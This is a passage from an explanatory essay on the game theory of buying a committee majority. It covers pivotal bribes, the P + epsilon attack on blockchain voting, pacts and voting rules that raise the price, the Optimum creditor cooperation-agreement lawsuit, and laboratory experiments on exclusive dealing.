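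The scheme is cheap only if the developer gets at least one vote more than it needs. If the developer made the offer to A and B alone, both would be decisive and it would owe 2.02. In a committee of 101, the developer has to make the offer to at least 52 members, but it could also make the offer to 70 or to everyone. The resulting majority can be narrow, large or unanimous, so the size of a majority doesn't show whether somebody bought it.

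When the developer approached the neighbours in turn, it got the sale for almost nothing only if it stood to gain at least 2. A developer that offers pivotal bribes can profitably impose a loss of 3 on the committee even if it gains only 0.10.

### What the scheme requires

The developer has to see how each member votes to know whom to pay, and the members have to believe its promise. Dal Bó assumes they do, and suggests that a company dealing with one legislature after another would keep its word to protect its reputation. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, add that the buyer must be able to afford the large payments, even though it expects never to make them. In the committee of 101, a developer that made only 52 offers would owe 51.51 if one of those members refused on principle. Offers to all 101 would protect it better, since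 the other votes would become decisive only if 50 members refused.

The scheme fails under unanimity, because each yes vote is decisive whenever the sale passes, so the developer owes 3.03. It also becomes more expensive if members dislike the act of voting yes itself, because the developer then has to compensate everyone it bribes for that dislike.

Pivotal bribes work even when the offers are secret. A neighbour who does better by voting yes in every case doesn't need to know what the developer has promised the others. Secrecy undermined divide and conquer because the buyer could quietly withdraw some of its large payments, but with pivotal bribes the buyer doesn't expect to make any large payments.

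Dal Bó also considers simpler offers. If the developer can pay only for a member's own vote, or only for the result, it has to promise slightly more than 1 to two of the three members, and the price returns to 2.

A developer that pays for votes needs funds in advance because it owes the money even if the sale fails, whereas one that pays for the result could use the proceeds. Under payment by result, A and B also gain nothing by agreeing to toss a coin for who votes yes, because they get no money unless the sale passes.

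A developer that can see only the number of yes votes can instead make complicated promises based on the vote share, which Dal Bó reports can also win a unanimous vote for negligible bribes. But this works only if the voters know about one another's offers, and voters can disrupt the scheme by choosing at random. To rig a general election this way, the buyer would probably have to advertise its bribes in the mass media.

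### When losses are private

So far, the neighbours have known exactly how much each of them would lose from the sale. Members of a real committee often don't know this about each other. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the example of a law that stops members of parliament from holding a second elected office. How much a member would lose depends on their chances of re-election, which colleagues can only guess.

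Suppose each neighbour's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that neighbour knows it. The developer publicly offers to pay a bribe *b* for each yes vote, decisive or not, and wants to be certain the sale passes. If an offer leaves several equilibria, Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that the neighbours play the one in which the sale is least likely to pass. This assumption rules out the miscoordination that made the simple penny offer work.

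If the developer bribes only A and B, each of their votes is decisive whenever the other accepts. A neighbour who would lose 0.9 might then refuse a bribe of 0.8. To be certain of both votes, the developer has to offer each of them 1, for a total of 2.

If it bribes all three, a neighbour accepts when the bribe is larger than

loss × chance of being decisive.

Suppose the other two each accept if their loss is below some cutoff *c*. Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each accepts with probability *c*. The chance that exactly one of them accepts is 2*c*(1 − *c*). A neighbour whose own loss is exactly *c* must be indifferent, so

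*b* = *c* × 2*c*(1 − *c*) = 2*c*²(1 − *c*).

At a bribe of 0.20, cutoffs of about 0.41 and 0.87 both satisfy the equation. The neighbours prefer 0.41, because the sale then passes only 37% of the time. The right-hand side peaks at 8/27, or about 0.296, when *c* = 2/3. At that bribe, the neighbours can still keep the chance of a sale down to 74%. If the developer offers slightly more, no cutoff satisfies the equation, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to accept. The developer then pays a total of about 3 × 8/27 = 8/9, or 0.89.

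The third bribe saves money because it makes the other votes less likely to be decisive. At the cutoff of 2/3, each neighbour has only a 4/9 chance of deciding the result. The bribe needed for each vote falls from 1 to 0.30, so three bribes cost less than two did.

The neighbours cannot defeat the scheme by agreeing that A will accept and that B and C will refuse. If the bribe is 0.30, anyone who would lose less than that accepts even if their vote is certain to be decisive, so each neighbour accepts at least 30% of the time. B can therefore be at most 70% sure of being decisive, and accepts if B's loss is below 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The same goes for the others, which makes each vote still less likely to be decisive. Repeating the argument eventually rules out every refusal.

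### Why the two own-vote prices differ

Dal Bó's developer pays 2 when it can pay only for members' own votes, while Louis-Sidois and Musolff's pays 0.89 under the same restriction. Part of the difference arises because Dal Bó's neighbours each lose 1 for certain, while Louis-Sidois and Musolff's each lose 0.5 on average.

The rest comes from uncertainty about the neighbours' losses. Suppose everyone knows that each neighbour would lose exactly 0.5, and the developer offers all three 0.30. They can agree that A takes the money while B and C refuse. B knows that C will refuse, so B's own refusal blocks the majority, which saves B 0.5 and costs only 0.30. C is in the same position, so both keep to the plan, and the developer has to pay two neighbours 0.5 each, for a total of 1. When losses are private, B cannot rely on C to refuse, because C may lose very little.

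In a committee of three, uncertainty lowers the price only from 1 to 0.89. The saving looks larger if 0.89 is compared with 2, the price of bribing a bare majority, but that price compensates two people for the greatest loss they could have.

In the 2019 working version, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff also compare their test of success with Dal Bó's. Dal Bó requires that a majority do better by voting yes whatever the others do, while Louis-Sidois and Musolff require only that the proposal pass in every equilibrium. The price is the same under both tests when losses are known, but meeting Dal Bó's test would still cost 2 when losses are private.

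The neighbours in this model can agree on a plan but don't learn one another's losses before voting. If they could prove their losses, any two who would each lose more than 0.30 could safely agree to refuse that bribe. Unsupported claims would be less useful, because a neighbour who pretends to have little to lose may take the money after persuading the others to refuse it.

### Why a larger committee can be cheaper

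With losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cheapest equal bribes go to every member. Louis-Sidois and Musolff's formulas give these prices:

| Members | Votes needed | Bribing a bare majority | Bribing everyone, votes cast together | Bribing everyone, votes cast in turn | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
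| 101 | 51 | 51 | 4.04 | 1.98 | 50.5 |

Adding two members to the committee of three without raising the threshold cuts the price from 0.89 to 0.69, because the extra votes make each vote less likely to decide the result. If the committee grows to 101 and still decides by simple majority, the price rises far more slowly than the damage. The buyer pays about 4 cents per member, and each member loses 50 cents on average.

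When members vote in turn, the buyer still makes all its offers beforehand, but each member sees the earlier votes. With three members and a bribe of 0.50 each, the last voter accepts half the time if their vote is decisive. An earlier voter who refuses can therefore stop the sale at most half the time, so refusing is worth no more than 0.50 and everyone accepts. In a large committee, many early voters rely on later ones to resist. The bribes total less than 2 for a simple majority of any size.

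These prices depend on how widely the losses vary. When losses are close together, members can again agree that some will accept while others refuse, and bribing everyone may no longer guarantee success. With other patterns of losses, unequal bribes can be cheaper. Suppose each of three members has an even chance of losing 0 or 1. Members who lose nothing always accept, so no member's vote has more than a 50% chance of being decisive. Bribes of 0.51 each win over members A and B, and C, whose vote no longer matters, accepts 0.01. The total is 1.03, compared with 1.50 for equal bribes.

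If offers are hidden, buying a majority in the committee of three costs 2 again, because the developer could secretly drop one neighbour and still win. Each neighbour therefore assumes that the developer has bribed only one other person. That would make both their votes decisive, so each neighbour wants 1.

Paying only for the result also brings the price back to 2, because a vote that doesn't change the result doesn't change the payment either. Paying according to the number of yes votes can save the buyer a little in larger committees. In one example with seven members and a threshold of four, the buyer pays 3.86 instead of 4.

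A buyer that can punish members may spend nothing. If it credibly threatens to fine each of the three neighbours slightly more than 8/27 for voting no, they all vote yes and it never has to collect, though it does need the means to carry out the threat.

The 2019 version illustrates the scheme with the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who went to prison for tampering with the jury at a 1962 trial. According to a former associate's testimony, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible. One juror wanted only Hoffa's support for a promotion, and the offers continued after another juror reported one. Small, barely hidden bribes to many people fit the model, but a federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so Hoffa needed only one juror to prevent a conviction and may have approached several to find one who would agree.

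### The same idea in blockchain voting

Programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, cannot observe outside facts such as the temperature in San Francisco. SchellingCoin is a proposed way to supply such facts. Many people vote on the answer, and those who vote with the majority earn a reward. If everyone expects the others to tell the truth, each voter has a financial incentive to tell the truth too.

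Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a way to break this scheme that the computer scientist Andrew Miller had devised. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. In the attack's name, P is the reward for voting with the majority and epsilon is a tiny extra sum. The attacker promises to pay P plus epsilon to everyone who votes for a false answer, but only if that answer loses. With a reward of 10 and an extra cent, a voter faces these payoffs:

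| | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for the false answer, no attacker | 0 | 10 |
| Vote for the false answer, with the attacker's promise | 10.01 | 10 |

Voting for the false answer now pays better whatever most of the others do, so everyone votes for it, it wins, and the attacker owes nothing. Like the pivotal bribe, the promise insures voters against an event that won't happen if they all accept. But here the voters still collect their usual reward, and the harm falls on people who rely on the answer. The voters suffer only if they own something that loses value when the system fails.

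Buterin discusses a form of counter-coordination in which voters try to take the attacker's money. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% for the false answer, the truth wins, the majority gets its reward and the attacker has to pay the minority. Voters might approximate this split by each choosing the truth with a probability slightly above one half. But a voter who gains by sometimes choosing the false answer gains more by always choosing it. Since every voter has the same incentive, they all choose the false answer and the attacker again pays nothing.

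That argument applies to voters who choose at random. An agreement with fixed roles would be harder to break. Suppose 101 voters agree on which 51 will tell the truth. If one of the 51 switches, the false answer wins and that voter still gets the ordinary reward of 10. If the false result also lowers the value of something the voters own, switching leaves that voter worse off. The agreement could then hold without enforcement, although it would fail if two of the 51 didn't vote. The attacker could respond by adding Dal Bó's clause, a promise to compensate anyone whose false vote is decisive.

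### Defences, and where the attack stands now

One defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, makes voters put down large deposits and takes more from the minority the closer the vote is. With a deposit of 200 and a reward of 10, the attacker would have to promise more than 210 a vote. A successful attacker would still pay nothing, but fewer attackers could credibly promise that much.

In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin proposed letting anyone challenge a result by staking a large sum. The system would then split into two copies, one for each answer, and users would choose between them. If they abandoned the false copy, a voter who challenged a false result would make a large profit, and honest voting would be the only equilibrium. This defence relies on people outside the vote recognising the truth and acting on it.

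A rival may also make the attack expensive. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that someone who would lose from the false answer can make the opposite promise. The winner pays nothing, but the loser may owe bribes to almost half the voters, so an attacker who doesn't know how rich its opponents are takes a serious risk. A reply to the post describes a more promising way for voters to coordinate against the attacker in systems that allow appeals and divide a fixed reward among the winners. Voters may gain by forcing an appeal, hoping that the attacker will run out of money in the next round and have to pay them.

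Buterin noted in 2015 that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions had the same weakness in theory but had survived in practice, perhaps because enough participants were altruistic that attackers doubted an attack would succeed.

The need for a believable promise now protects less against bribery, because a program can check cryptographic proof that someone has done what the briber wanted and release the payment automatically, so neither side has to trust the other. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain* (2025) presents three working programs of this kind for Ethereum. In one of the attacks, the optimal bribe is about $34,000 for each validator, a participant who helps confirm transactions. The briber actually pays this money, so the programs show that automated promises are practical but do not show that control of Ethereum is free.

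Designers can deter bribery with penalties. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) studies a system whose members should raise an alarm during an attack. Bribing them to stay silent is unprofitable if the attacker would gain less than the total penalty all the members would incur.

The P + epsilon attack remains a concern for new systems. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a blockchain court in which randomly chosen jurors vote on disputes. The votes are secret at first, but this doesn't stop a buyer from paying for individual votes, because jurors can prove to a briber how they voted. Appeals enlarge the jury from 3 to 7, 15 and then 31. An attacker who starts with the first jury and faces an appeal every time needs majorities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 30 votes in all. Schuh also expects a corrupt final ruling to destroy the value of the tokens the attacker must hold.

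In Schuh's example, a juror earns a basic fee of 5 and risks a penalty of 200, so if both are in dollars, 30 votes would cost at least 6,150 in a dispute over 2,000. That strongly deters ordinary bribery, but an attacker using P + epsilon would have to promise the money rather than spend it. The defence also depends on the losing side continuing to appeal, and the attacker could pay that side to stop.

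## Enforceable pacts and voting rules that raise the price

The three neighbours cannot talk their way out of a pivotal bribe, because each of them does better by voting yes whatever the others do. To resist it, they have to change what a yes vote costs, what the developer can see, or how many votes the sale needs. Dal Bó works out what each kind of change does to the price. If each neighbour loses 1 when the sale passes, a developer that knows how to use pivotal bribes has to pay the following:

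| Defence | Price of the sale |
|---|---|
| None | almost 0 |
| A pact under which each yes vote costs *t* | 3*t* or 2(1 + *t*), whichever is less |
| A personal cost *h* of voting yes | 3*h* or 2(1 + *h*), whichever is less |
| Secret ballot | 2 |
| Unanimity | 3 |
| A right to switch to unanimity with one, two or three votes | 3, 2 or 1 |

### A pact that fines yes votes

Dal Bó suggests that committee members could sign a contract that makes those who vote yes pay those who vote no. For example, each neighbour could promise to pay *t*/2 to every colleague who votes no. Leaving aside the bribes and the loss of the green, a neighbour then receives or pays these amounts:

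| | Neither of the others votes yes | One of the others votes yes | Both of the others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | −*t* | −*t*/2 | 0 |
| Vote no | 0 | +*t*/2 | +*t* |

In every column, voting yes leaves the neighbour worse off by *t*. The developer can either offer pivotal bribes to all three neighbours and add *t* to each, which costs 3*t*, or pay two of them for both the pact and the loss of the green, which costs 2(1 + *t*). The first option is cheaper when *t* is below 2.

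A developer that gains 2.5 from the sale could buy the unprotected committee for three cents. If the neighbours set *t* at 0.84, the cheaper method costs 2.52 and the developer gives up. The pact then costs the neighbours nothing, because they all vote no and their payments cancel out. It also stops the same developer from buying the votes one at a time. A would want 1.84, because A could end the scheme by refusing, and B would want 0.84. The total of 2.68 is more than the developer would gain.

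The neighbours can also use a pact to sell their votes for almost the developer's whole gain. If the developer gains 6, they can set *t* just below 2. The developer then pays almost 6, everyone votes yes, and the neighbours owe one another nothing. Each collects almost 2 for a loss of 1.

To choose *t* well, the neighbours need a fair idea of the developer's gain. If they set *t* at 0.5, the developer that gains 2.5 will pay the price of 1.50, and each neighbour will receive 0.50 for a loss of 1. If they set *t* at 2, a developer that gains 4.5 will walk away, even though its gain would cover their combined loss of 3 and leave 1.5 to share.

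### Can the buyer pay the fines?

A buyer can try to break a pact by reimbursing members for its penalties, and the price of 3*t* already allows for this. The developer actually has to spend that money, unlike the compensation in a pivotal bribe, which never falls due. This is because the pact penalises every yes vote, decisive or not. If it penalised only decisive votes, the developer could promise to cover the penalty in that case and would again owe almost nothing.

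The neighbours could make reimbursement useless by tying the fine to the bribe. If anyone who votes yes must hand over whatever the developer paid them plus a penny, a bigger bribe brings a bigger fine, and no offer makes selling worthwhile. This requires the neighbours to find out about the bribe, which is hard if the developer gives a voter's cousin a job instead of paying the voter cash.

The developer might instead try to get the pact cancelled under its own rules. If two of the three neighbours can cancel it in an open vote, the developer can offer pivotal bribes for the cancellation and then for the sale, at a total cost of six cents. The neighbours can prevent this by requiring unanimous consent to cancel. Each of them would then be decisive and would want full compensation, so cancelling the pact would cost 3.

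The person who enforces the pact is another weak point. A neighbour who decides whether to collect the fines loses only 1 from the sale, so they may waive the fines for slightly more than 1. The developer could then buy the other votes for very little. A court with no stake in the green is harder to buy this way.

### When voting yes carries a personal cost

Committee members may face a penalty without signing anything. A legislator who votes for a harmful project may lose the next election, and some people dislike voting against their conscience. A personal penalty of *h* affects the developer's price in the same way as the fine.

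A personal cost of 0.10 raises the price from three cents to about 0.30, and a cost of 0.50 raises it to 1.50. When the personal cost is above 2, the developer spends less by buying two members outright. At a personal cost of 3, the price is 8. A moderate cost still leaves the group badly underpaid. At 0.50, the three members lose 4.50 in total, including the personal cost of their votes, and receive 1.50.

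For larger committees, Dal Bó multiplies the personal cost by the number of members. This overstates the price, because the developer needs only one vote more than a majority. In a committee of 101 with a personal cost of 0.10, the developer can bribe 52 members for 5.20 rather than all 101 for 10.10.

Personal costs may explain why legislators make an effort to show constituents how they voted, even when their votes didn't affect the outcome. A reputation for being punished for bad votes makes a legislator more expensive to buy. But a government can get around this by directing the pivotal bribe to the constituents. If it promises a district public works in return for its representative's vote, voters may no longer punish that vote, in which case the price falls back towards zero.

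### When secret ballots help

A secret ballot rules out pivotal bribes, so the developer has to pay 2 instead of almost nothing. Secrecy therefore makes the result much more expensive to buy when people vote only on their own behalf, as in a general election.

Secret ballots work differently for representatives, because they also hide votes from constituents. In Dal Bó's model, constituents who see a bad project pass in a secret vote know that a majority sold their votes, but not which members did. They replace everyone, so each member loses 1 from the project and *h* from losing office. The developer has to compensate two members for both losses, which costs 2(1 + *h*). If the votes are public, only those who voted yes lose office, and the price is 3*h* or 2(1 + *h*), whichever is less.

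With *h* at 0.50, the project costs the buyer 3 under secret voting and 1.50 under open voting. With *h* at 3, it costs 8 under either rule. Open voting never makes the committee more expensive to buy in this model, but once *h* reaches 2 it doesn't make it cheaper either, and it lets voters remove the corrupt members while keeping the honest ones. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless pressure from constituents is both strong and well informed. If constituents would punish a member for opposing a bad project, open voting helps the buyer.

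A secret ballot also has to hide votes from the buyer. If the developer has a spy on the committee, secrecy hides the votes only from constituents.

Dal Bó applies the rule to central banks. In 2004, the European Central Bank kept its members' votes secret, while the US Federal Reserve published them. Dal Bó argues that this makes sense because European board members represent countries that might pressure them, whereas regional ties are not a problem at the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve fits this argument imperfectly, because presidents of regional reserve banks hold five of the twelve votes on the committee that sets US interest rates.

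If neighbours cannot tell whom to fine, they could instead each put down a deposit that goes to a charity if the sale passes. A deposit of 0.50 would raise each neighbour's loss to 1.50 and the price of a majority from 2 to 3. But if the developer paid that price, the neighbour it left out would lose both the green and the deposit.

### Changing how many votes the sale needs

Unanimity raises the price to 3, but it also lets any member block a project, even one that would benefit the whole group. Dal Bó therefore considers a committee that normally decides by majority but can switch to unanimity after hearing the developer's offers. Members vote on the switch in secret, then on the sale in public.

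If the developer offers everyone a pivotal bribe, each neighbour wants the switch, because the sale will fail under unanimity. The developer therefore has to prevent the switch. If the switch needs *M* votes out of *N*, the developer must win over *N* − *M* + 1 members and compensate each of them in full. The price is

(*N* − *M* + 1) × each member's loss.

The developer can't see who votes against the switch to unanimity, but it can still give members a reason to oppose it. It promises the chosen members full compensation if everyone votes for the sale, and offers the rest only pivotal bribes. Under majority rule, everyone votes for the sale and the chosen members are compensated. Under unanimity, a member offered only a pivotal bribe would veto the sale, and nobody would be compensated. The chosen members are therefore slightly better off if the switch fails, so they vote against it.

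In the committee of three, preventing the switch costs the developer 3 if a single neighbour can demand it, 2 if it takes two votes, and 1 if it takes all three. The rule therefore protects the group best when the fewest votes are needed to trigger the switch. In a committee of 101, the price rises to 51 if the switch needs a simple majority, but only to 1 if it needs every vote, because the developer can then prevent it by buying a single member.

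If members voted on the switch in public, the developer could use pivotal bribes on that vote too. If any one member can demand the switch, every member effectively has a veto, which has the same drawback as requiring unanimity.

A committee with some members nobody can bribe doesn't have to go so far. Suppose 20 of the 101 members would refuse any offer. With a threshold of 81, the developer needs every remaining member and has to pay 81. With a threshold of 80, it has one vote to spare and can use pivotal bribes that cost almost nothing. The committee therefore must not overestimate how many of its members are honest. Dal Bó sees something similar in the US Congress, where legislators can send a bill through an extra committee and so raise the support it needs.

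### What a pact requires

A pact needs members who have something to lose, a way to find out who has broken it, and someone to impose the penalty. Neighbours may lack the money to make large payments to one another, and legislators may not be able to write contracts about their votes. Dal Bó suggests that legislators may form political parties partly for this reason. A party that can reward and punish its members makes their promises to one another believable. A union can do the same for workers if it can discipline those who make separate deals.

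The neighbours should also sign the pact before the offers arrive. None of them yet knows who will get the best offer, so all three gain by signing. Once the developer has offered A and B 1.01 each, each stands to gain a cent from the sale, and only C still wants a pact. C could pay A to refuse, but would have to raise that payment each time the developer raised its offer.

The pact doesn't need all three voters. A and B could agree that if only one of them votes yes, that voter pays the other *t*. The developer would have to pay 2*t* to win all three votes with pivotal bribes, or 2 + *t* to buy C and either A or B outright. To stop a developer that gains 2.5, A and B would need a fine of 1.26, compared with 0.84 if all three joined. C would get the same protection without risking a fine.

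Members' promises must also be binding. Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, study voters who promise one another money that depends on the result of a vote. There is no outside buyer, and the reform they vote on benefits the group as a whole. Suppose it needs two of three votes, and A would gain 5, B would gain 1 and C would lose 3. C could pay B 2 to vote against it, and both would be better off than if it passed. A can prevent this by promising B and C a total of 2 if the reform passes, because they would then gain nothing jointly from defeating it.

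Lazrak and Zhang show that there is always a set of promises that no group of voters would want to overturn together, provided nobody can reduce a promise without the recipient's consent. If people can withdraw promises on their own, there may not even be a Nash equilibrium. An outside buyer would make the supporters' task harder. If the buyer offered B and C a further 1 to defeat the reform, A would have to promise them 3 instead of 2.

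Unions also cannot discipline workers who never joined. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) models a party that contracts with one agent while an outsider, whom the contract cannot cover, also affects the result. One application is a union that bargains over its members' jobs while other workers are available. The agent and the outsider each act on what they expect the other to do, so the same contract can lead to more than one result. The contracting party has to give up some of its gains to rule out the bad results. It sometimes does better to keep the contract private, though it would always prefer a public contract if it could count on the best result. The model has only one agent and one outsider, so it does not put a price on a majority, but it suggests that a pact's members should consider how people outside it will react.

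Law can provide the enforcement that a group lacks, or forbid it. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) examine both possibilities in fields such as labour law, the settlement of lawsuits and antitrust. They use a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but cooperates only if they expect the others to, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to defect now but may lose future cooperation by doing so. Better communication can be enough to produce cooperation in the stag hunt, but the prisoner's dilemma requires some way to punish defectors.

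They also argue that dividing a group can be good for society. Competition authorities, for example, try to divide price-fixing sellers by offering leniency to the first one that confesses. A pact among the neighbours prevents a sale that would cost them more than the developer gains, whereas a pact among price-fixers protects its members at their customers' expense. Courts therefore have to ask who pays for the coordination, and they recently faced a difficult case involving lenders.

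### Creditors who bind themselves

A company that cannot pay its debts may offer some lenders better terms in return for supporting a plan that hurts the others. In a *cooperation agreement*, lenders promise one another not to make separate deals with the borrower. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Why Lender Co-Op Agreements Should Withstand US Antitrust Scrutiny*, borrowers complain that these agreements make it hard to "divide and conquer" their creditors. The law firm defends the agreements and argues that borrowers also benefit because they can negotiate with one group instead of many.

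The best-known dispute involves Optimum Communications, an American internet provider formerly called Altice USA. Bloomberg Law's *Altice USA Sues Apollo, Ares, BlackRock Over Cooperation Pact* (2025) reports that the company filed an antitrust suit against some of its creditors in November 2025, before talks on restructuring $26 billion of debt.

ION Analytics' *Optimum Communications claims its creditors control leveraged finance market in antitrust attack* reports what Optimum alleges about its creditors' pact. The members hold 99% of the company's loans and bonds, and a steering committee of large investment firms leads them. The agreement lasts 18 months and can be extended by another 18. Members have told Optimum that they cannot even discuss a separate deal. Cadwalader's *Cooperation Agreements Under Fire* (2026), which covers this suit and a similar one, adds that the pact has a two-thirds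 supermajority rule.

These terms meet several of the requirements for a strong pact. Because the pact covers 99% of the debt, Optimum could not form a majority from outsiders. The ban on separate talks makes it harder to find out which members would sell and for how much. The supermajority rule is a possible weakness, since a borrower that persuaded two thirds of the group might not need the rest. The remaining third is better protected if the pact guarantees every member the same terms. The time limit also gives a borrower a reason to wait, if it can last that long.

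Optimum calls the group an illegal cartel that has shut it out of the credit market. It alleges that the members control about 88% of the market for lending to heavily indebted companies, so it has few other places to borrow. The lenders reply that creditors are entitled to work together when a borrower tries to renegotiate, and that courts in similar cases have found that antitrust law does not apply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apollo, BlackRock, Oaktree Ask Judge to Toss Altice Lawsuit* (2026). SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, supports the lenders. Its *Optimum Communications v. Apollo, et al* (2026) presents the pacts as a use of contractual rights that can make restructuring more efficient.

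The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that competitors who cooperate for a legitimate purpose may generally restrict one another's behaviour in ways that serve that purpose, but not in ways unconnected to it. A promise not to undercut fellow lenders when renegotiating existing loans seems easy to defend on this basis. A promise to refuse Optimum new loans would be harder to defend, because lenders would normally compete for that business.

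Bloomberg Law's *Altice Suit Against Lenders to Proceed Pending Dismissal Request* (2026) reported in February that the judge had let evidence gathering continue while considering whether to dismiss the case. The two sides were still arguing over dismissal in April, according to Law360's *Optimum Communications, Inc. et al v. Apollo Capital Management, L.P. et al* (2026). By then, Optimum had also accused the lenders of bullying its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, into withdrawing, which the lenders deny.

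In June 2026, Optimum tried to make holding out less attractive. It announced a deal that would move more assets out of the lenders' reach, so that they might recover less in a bankruptcy (Bloomberg Law, *Optimum Pushes Apollo, Ares Feud to Brink With Asset Shift*, 2026). It also warned that forcing a resolution could trigger more than $4 billion in taxes (Bloomberg Law, *Bondholders Rocked by $4 Billion Tax Threat in Optimum Feud*, 2026). As in Segal's model, making refusal worse for the targets lowers the price. This might work even against a united group, because a pact that stops members from selling separately does not by itself preserve the value of what they hold.

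The creditors sued in turn in September, alleging that Optimum had improperly transferred billions of dollars in assets, which Optimum denies. *Debt-Plagued ISP Optimum Close to Handing the Keys to Lenders, Resolving Litigation* (Hearn, 2026) summarises press reports that by October the two sides were close to a deal that would give the lenders control of the company and settle litigation. They had not announced a deal by early December. *Optimum risks default after missing a $76 million payment* (Hooke, 2026) reports that the company skipped that interest payment on 1 December while it continued to negotiate, after withholding about $102.5 million in November. If a settlement ends the antitrust suit, the case will not establish whether such pacts are legal.

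It is also too early to know how much the pact has raised the lenders' recoveries. The pact made it difficult for Optimum to raise cash, and the reported deal would give the lenders considerable power, but a company with so much debt might have had to give up control anyway. To measure the pact's effect, we would need to know what the same lenders would have recovered without it, and subtract what they lost through the asset transfers and the legal fight that followed.

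## Checking the predictions against laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, economists can measure what coordination is worth by paying volunteers to play the same game many times, with and without a way to coordinate. They can't do this with the Optimum dispute, because nobody can rerun it without the creditors' pact. In the best-known experiments, one buyer faces two targets and succeeds if either accepts. The targets can at most talk to each other, and they cannot enforce a pact.

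In theory, talking to each other should protect these targets from low equal offers, but not from an offer that pays one of them in full or from a buyer who approaches them one at a time.

### What sellers paid when customers could not talk

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) had 198 students in Copenhagen play the exclusive-dealing game without talking to each other. Each group had one seller and two customers. If both customers refused the seller's contract, each earned 500 points and the seller earned 50. If either signed, the rival stayed out. Each customer then earned 165 points, plus the seller's payment if they had signed, and the seller earned 500 minus its payments. Before payments, exclusion therefore lowered each customer's earnings by 335 points and raised the seller's by 450. The students played 20 rounds with changing partners and earned about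 €19 each.

| How the seller made its offers | Predicted exclusion | Predicted price | Actual exclusion | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both customers | 0 to 100% | 0 to 450 | 53% | 286 |
| Different offers, made at once | 100% | 0 to 336 | 59% | 254 |
| In turn, first offer public | 100% | 0 or 1 | 81% | 248 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 100% | 0 or 1 | 74% | 261 |

The price is the average amount the seller paid in rounds where it kept the rival out. Sellers paid less than half of the 670 that exclusion cost the two customers, but still far more than nothing.

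When sellers had to make equal offers, customers refused the few offers of 35 or less and 95% of those between 36 and 135, although they had no way to agree on refusing. A customer who thinks the other is equally likely to sign or refuse should want at least 167.5, half the loss of 335, because refusing has a 50% chance of avoiding that loss. Most offers were between 136 and 235, and customers accepted 36% of them. So customers did sometimes fail to coordinate, but usually only after the seller had offered a substantial sum. The developer's penny, 1% of each neighbour's loss, would probably have failed with these students.

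Letting sellers make different offers to each customer made no significant difference to exclusion, although it was predicted to guarantee it. Sellers offered one customer more than 335 in 97 of 360 cases, and usually offered the other very little. They earned an average of 119 from these divide-and-conquer offers and 183 from the rest. Fully compensating one customer used up most of the seller's gain, and 29% of customers refused even offers above 335. When customers couldn't talk to each other, sellers did better by making two moderate offers and hoping one customer would sign.

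Approaching the customers in turn raised exclusion, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that the first customer will sign for at most one point. When offers were public, sellers offered that customer an average of 182 points, and 39% of first customers still refused. Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People in that game often reject small shares, so proposers offer more.

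The results also suggest a financial reason for refusing. After a first customer refused a public offer, the second signed 51% of the time, so the first customer had a 49% chance of saving 335 by refusing, which is worth about 164. When the first offer was secret, the same calculation gives about 191. The average first offers, 182 and 186, were close to these values. First customers may have been responding sensibly to a threat that sellers often failed to carry out.

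Sellers failed partly because they offered the second customer more than 335 points in only 64% of these public cases. A quarter of the customers who received such an offer refused it. Exclusion after a first refusal cost 346 points on average, 11 more than the customer's loss. A second customer could save the first one 335 points by giving up about 11 points, worth roughly three euro cents. The theory assumes that a target sells as soon as the payment exceeds the loss by a penny, but a real buyer may have to pay a larger margin to someone who cares about the other targets.

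Experience helped sellers a little. When they made public offers in turn, the price fell by about two points a round, too slowly to get near zero in 20 rounds.

### Letting the customers talk

Landeo and Spier ran a similar game with one seller and two customers, and in some sessions let the customers tell each other their intentions before answering the seller. When the seller had to make both customers the same offer, communication reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more. Both changes are in the direction coalition-proofness predicts.

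Among customers who could talk, exclusion was more common when the seller could make them different offers than when it had to treat them alike. This also fits the theory, but it doesn't show that talking made customers worse off, because customers could talk in both cases.

Landeo and Spier also found that sellers used divide and conquer more often when customers could talk to each other. In the Copenhagen experiment, where customers couldn't talk, divide-and-conquer offers were less profitable than middling ones. These results suggest that buyers of a majority turn to divide and conquer when they can no longer rely on their targets failing to coordinate. According to Boone and colleagues, Landeo and Spier found that when customers couldn't talk, making them different offers led to no more exclusion than making them equal ones. Boone and colleagues found the same in their own experiment.

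Whether a person or a computer makes the offer also matters. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, describes sessions in which customers knew they were dealing with a computer, which repeated offers that human sellers had made earlier. Customers were more likely to sign when a person had chosen the offer. Landeo suggests that they wanted to repay a seller who seemed fair, at the expense of a rival they couldn't see. A concern for fairness can therefore help the buyer as well as the targets. It makes people turn down insulting offers, but it may also make them accept a decent-looking offer that harms somebody else.

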